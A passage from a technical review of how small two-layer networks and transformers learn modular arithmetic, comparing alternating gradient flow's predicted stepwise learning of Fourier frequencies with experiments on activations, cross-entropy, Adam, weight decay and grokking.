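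The change between these regimes appears to be gradual. Marchetti and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's Fourier energy lies in one irrep and found that training became more stepwise as the starting weights shrank, with new neurons activating at later stages. These measurements are better evidence than a loss curve alone because they show what individual neurons do, but the researchers do not say how large the starting weights must be for the steps to disappear. Kunin and colleagues likewise found that the loss curves of diagonal linear networks approached AGF's staircase as α shrank.

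### Coefficients that are close together or very small

Networks tend to learn irreps of similar power simultaneously, so Marchetti and colleagues spaced the coefficients of their encoding vectors well apart. They also warn that a network may not learn irreps with very small coefficients at all.

The spacing needed for distinct steps depends on the starting weights. The table uses the lower bound on jump times for p = 20 and compares a frequency with coefficient 10 to one that is slightly weaker. For comparison, if a balanced group of six neurons learns the stronger frequency, its drop takes about 0.27 units of time.

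| Starting length | Earliest jump, coefficient 10 | Extra wait, coefficient 9 | Extra wait, coefficient 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 110 | 41 | 3.4 |

At a starting length of 0.1, a 10 percent difference barely separates the two drops, and a 1 percent difference doesn't separate them at all. At 0.001, even a 1 percent difference leaves a visible plateau between them. The steps are blurrier in a real network, because the neurons at one frequency activate at different times, which widens each drop.

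An experiment can also miss a step because the frequency's coefficient is very small. If the running example had a fourth frequency with coefficient 1, its earliest jump for neurons of length 0.01 would come at about time 11,000, a thousand times later than the first jump. Gradient flow might eventually learn this frequency, but most experiments would end long before then. The loss curve would barely show that it was missing, because it would contribute only 0.05 to the loss, less than 1 percent of the total.

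### Other activations

Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with several standard activations to combine two or three elements of a cyclic group. Linear networks failed, as the theory predicts. ReLU networks, tanh networks combining three elements, and GeLU networks combining two had learning curves similar to those of networks with polynomial activations, and they learned the irreps in a comparable order. Tanh networks combining two elements and GeLU networks combining three seemed to learn several irreps closer to simultaneously.

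The Taylor series around zero suggest why:

tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + …

GeLU(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π) − z⁴/(6√(2π)) + …

The theory needs a term of degree k, because this is the lowest degree that can contain the product of all k inputs. Tanh has no z² term, and GeLU has no z³ term.

Higher-degree terms also contain all the inputs, but they do not help a neuron with a single frequency. For tanh at k = 2, the cubic term produces −A²B − AB², where A and B are the neuron's two inner products. If the neuron has only frequency ξ, then A² is a constant plus a wave of frequency 2ξ. A² would have to contain frequency ξ to match the target, which happens only if 3ξ is a multiple of p. But a neuron with both ξ and 2ξ can have positive utility. This calculation goes beyond the paper, but it fits the observation that several irreps seemed to appear together. The same argument applies to GeLU at k = 3, where the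 fourth-degree term contains products such as A²BC, with C the third inner product.

ReLU fits this explanation less neatly. Its nonlinear part, |z|/2, is even, so at k = 3 it should help a single-frequency neuron no more than GeLU does. But Marchetti and colleagues list ReLU among the activations that behaved as expected, without restricting this to k = 2. The missing term may therefore be only part of the explanation.

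Networks that learn modes in a similar order can still differ in timing. A ReLU neuron's output contains only one factor from its input weights and one from its output weights, so its utility is quadratic. Its waiting time should therefore grow like ln(1/α), as in a two-layer linear network, rather than like 1/α.

### Cross-entropy

For small weights, cross-entropy produces nearly the same first plateau as squared error. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that at this stage, minimizing cross-entropy approximately maximizes the average margin, where the margin is the correct answer's score minus the mean score of all answers.

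The two losses differ after the network learns its first frequency. Under squared error, learning ξ leaves the residual at every other frequency unchanged. Cross-entropy first converts the outputs into probabilities, and this conversion mixes the frequencies. Suppose p is large, the inputs are one-hot, and the output is a single wave, κ cos(2πξ(c − a − b)/p). Relative to the start of training, the residual at the multiple mξ is then

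1 − I_m(κ)/I₀(κ),

where I_m is a modified Bessel function. For κ = 10, this gives the following values.

| Frequency | Residual left under cross-entropy | Residual left under squared error after learning ξ |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | 5% | 0% |
| 2ξ | 19% | 100% |
| 3ξ | 38% | 100% |
| 10ξ | 99% | 100% |

The first frequency slows the learning of some others, especially its low multiples. The loss can also keep falling without any new frequency, because for prime p the network can scale up the wave it has already learned. So even if the network learns new frequencies separately, the loss doesn't have to stay flat between them or drop to the levels that the squared-error theory predicts.

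### Adam, minibatches and normalized gradients

With gradient flow, plateaus are long because small weights have tiny gradients. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, largely removes this effect by dividing each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the sign of the gradient stays the same, each step is then about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient is. A weight of 0.01 can double in about ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001. (Adam adds a small constant to the divisor, so this stops being true for extremely small gradients.)

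Adam can also mix frequencies. If the gradient is a cosine of frequency 1 and every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, the update is a square wave. For p = 20, this square wave contains frequency 3 at about 34 percent of the amplitude of frequency 1, and frequency 5 at about 22 percent. In the running example, a neuron learning frequency 1 could therefore acquire frequencies 3 and 5 at the same time. Real Adam runs are more complicated because the gradients change during training, but the equations that treat each frequency separately still do not apply to Adam.

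The existing experiments with Adam give little information about the order in which frequencies appear. Marchetti and colleagues used Adam in their 2,205 runs on network width, with batches of 1,000 freshly sampled sequences and a limit on the size of the gradient. They report the final loss, but not when each frequency appeared. Sampling noise was fairly small for two numbers modulo 22, because a batch is about twice the size of the whole table. For six numbers, there are more than 113 million possible sequences, so a batch covers a tiny fraction of them.

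Minibatches alone should not remove the first plateau. With squared activation, each example's gradient is quadratic in a dormant neuron's weights, so the sampling noise shrinks along with the average gradient, and neither moves the neuron quickly away from zero. But noise can change how the direction of a neuron's weights evolves, and therefore which frequency it learns.

Even the theory for general groups does not use ordinary gradient flow. Marchetti and colleagues give each neuron its own learning rate, which for k = 2 is ln(1/α)/ℓ, where ℓ is the neuron's length. This cancels one factor of ℓ, and the growth equation becomes

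dℓ/dt = 3 ln(1/α) ℓ U(n).

Growth is then exponential, as in a two-layer linear network, and as α shrinks, neurons spend a vanishing share of the plateau turning. A neuron's random head start matters less, and the utility it reaches after turning determines its jump time. The predicted order is therefore more reliable when the coefficients differ, provided that some neuron turns toward the strongest frequency. If the coefficients are equal, smaller weights no longer separate the frequencies, because neurons of equal utility grow almost together.

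### Held-out data and the stages of grokking

All the results on stepwise learning so far assume the network trains on the whole table. He et al. also trained a network with ReLU and strong weight decay on 75 percent of the pairs for p = 23, and divided its grokking into three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorized the training pairs. Its two inputs share the same weights, so it gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a). By about step 1,000, it had learned the pairs that appear in the training data in both orders, but its accuracy on those that appear in only one order had fallen to zero. It then memorized these as well. By the end of this stage, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 70 percent, but the network had not learned addition. Symmetry explains almost all of this accuracy, because about 72 percent of randomly held-out pairs should have their mirror image in the training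 set, and the network failed on pairs that did not.

By step 2,200, the neurons had begun to show a single-frequency pattern, along with noise at other frequencies. In the second stage, the dominant frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the loss on held-out pairs fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay became the main influence. The weights shrank, and accuracy on held-out pairs slowly approached 100 percent.

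These stages differ from the steps of AGF. He et al. tracked averages of the phase error, each neuron's concentration on one frequency, and the length of the weights. These averages would change in much the same way whether the neurons specialized in all 11 frequencies at once or one after another. For one-hot inputs and 512 neurons, the theory predicts that the network learns frequencies at overlapping times, so a smooth change in the averages is not evidence against it.

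Wang and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in their runs with partly random labels, which used 80 percent of the table for training.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones, but fails on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | Nearly perfect on correct labels, random labels and held-out pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalizes and ignores the random labels |
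| 0.001 | Does not converge |

They explain this with the cutoff of 1/λ that weight decay sets for the activation clocks. A little weight decay removes slow-growing components, and too much removes every component. When some neurons did grow, nearly all the growth came from the correctly labeled examples, and accuracy rose at the same time. The cutoff could also permanently remove a weak frequency. In the idealized running example with a fourth frequency of coefficient 1, any λ above about 0.0001 would prevent neurons of starting length 0.01 from learning that frequency.

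Missing pairs also change the start of training. Averaged over random choices of training data, the leading Fourier part of the gradient keeps its form, but random labels reduce its size by the fraction of wrong labels. Any particular choice of data also adds a sampling error. On the full table, the linear part of the activation largely averages out. When pairs are missing, some answers never appear with a given first number, and the network can lower its training loss by learning which ones. For activations with a linear term, such as GELU, Wang and colleagues' bound allows the sampling error to be proportional to the weights, while the Fourier part is proportional to their square. Very small starting weights could therefore favor memorization when the table is incomplete, the opposite of their effect on the full table.

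Wang and colleagues also found that the loss initially fell faster with random labels than with correct ones. Random assignment makes some answers appear more than once with the same input number, and these repetitions reinforce each other early in training. An early drop in the loss therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a frequency.

### Tracking frequencies during grokking

Researchers must measure each frequency throughout training to find out whether frequencies arrive one by one in such runs, but many studies examine only the finished network. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked with others that learned steadily and found that in both, most neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. The average concentration was 0.43 and 0.53, on a measure that equals 1 when all the weight is on one Fourier component. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*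 (2026), the five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5 percent of the energy in a transformer's learned number vectors, compared with about 75 percent in networks without attention. These comparisons show that different forms of training can lead to similar features, but they do not show whether the networks acquire those features in the same order.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) tracked the Fourier spectrum of the number vectors in a transformer trained on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 197. The spectrum was diffuse at first and gradually concentrated on a few frequencies. This pattern could come from several frequencies growing together or from overlapping steps.

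*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) used a matrix that records how similar the network's gradients are for different inputs. In a network without attention, it compared a block of 56 of the matrix's eigenvectors with the Fourier modes of the sum at successive checkpoints. This comparison shows when the block as a whole comes to resemble the modes, but not when each mode appears. The study also examined a transformer that relied on only two key frequencies, which were 1 and 12 in that run. A network with so few frequencies would be a good place to look for modes appearing at separate times.

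*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) reports the largest set of runs. Sivasankar trained 180 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo three primes and composition in six finite groups, using AdamW, weight decay and partial data. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication, so they also have Fourier frequencies. Every 100 steps, he found the strongest irrep in each hidden unit and counted how many units had the same one. For multiplication, his threshold was slightly more than half of the units sharing a frequency.

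For p = 59 and p = 97, 35 of the 39 networks that stayed above this threshold for 500 steps first reached it after memorizing the training data but before generalizing. For p = 113, 12 of 20 did. One frequency can therefore dominate a large part of a transformer's hidden layer well before accuracy on held-out pairs improves. But the measure counts only the most common frequency, so it doesn't show when the others arrive. The time at which units agreed correlated only weakly with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

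These results do not rule out stepwise learning in transformers, but they do not test AGF's predicted order either. A test would need to measure the strength of each frequency over time, preferably with inputs whose coefficients differ. Most of these experiments use symbols or one-hot inputs, for which the theory predicts no fixed order.

### Smooth curves and the limits of AGF

Kunin and colleagues say that a general proof that AGF matches gradient flow as α goes to zero is still missing, one of several limits they describe in their framework. To support the match, they cite a theorem by Bakhtin about smooth systems that start at a critical point and receive vanishingly small random disturbances. After time is rescaled, such systems jump from one critical point to another. Small random starting weights are a different kind of disturbance, so the theorem makes these jumps plausible for these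 networks but does not prove them.

AGF also covers only two-layer networks and models that can be written in a similar form. The transformer that Kunin and colleagues analyze is much simpler than those in the grokking experiments. It has one layer of attention heads and no softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights, and it learns linear regression from examples in its input, one principal component at a time.

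Loss curves often show no visible steps, which is the most practical objection to AGF. Kunin and colleagues accept that AGF may apply only in certain regimes, but they point to work suggesting that many small transitions can add up to a smooth curve.

AGF's formulas show how this could work. Suppose an encoding vector has many frequencies, with coefficients proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The k-th frequency then contributes to the loss in proportion to 1/k², and its earliest jump time is proportional to k³.

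| Frequency | Earliest jump time relative to the first | Share of the remaining loss that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 61% |
| 10th | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100th | 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

The first few steps would be easy to see, but later ones would soon become too small to see. On a log-log plot, the loss would approach a straight line, falling roughly as t^(−1/3). Random differences between neurons would smooth the curve further.

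However, a smooth loss curve is not evidence for hidden steps. Suppose instead that every mode starts learning immediately and approaches its target exponentially at a rate proportional to 1/k³. With the same contributions to the loss, the total again falls roughly as t^(−1/3). The two cases differ only in whether each mode waits and then rises quickly or rises from the beginning.

Kunin and colleagues tracked separate modes in this way when they tested their jump-time formula on linear networks. But their modular-addition experiment used only three frequencies with widely spaced coefficients, so it did not test whether many hidden steps produce a smooth curve in modular addition.
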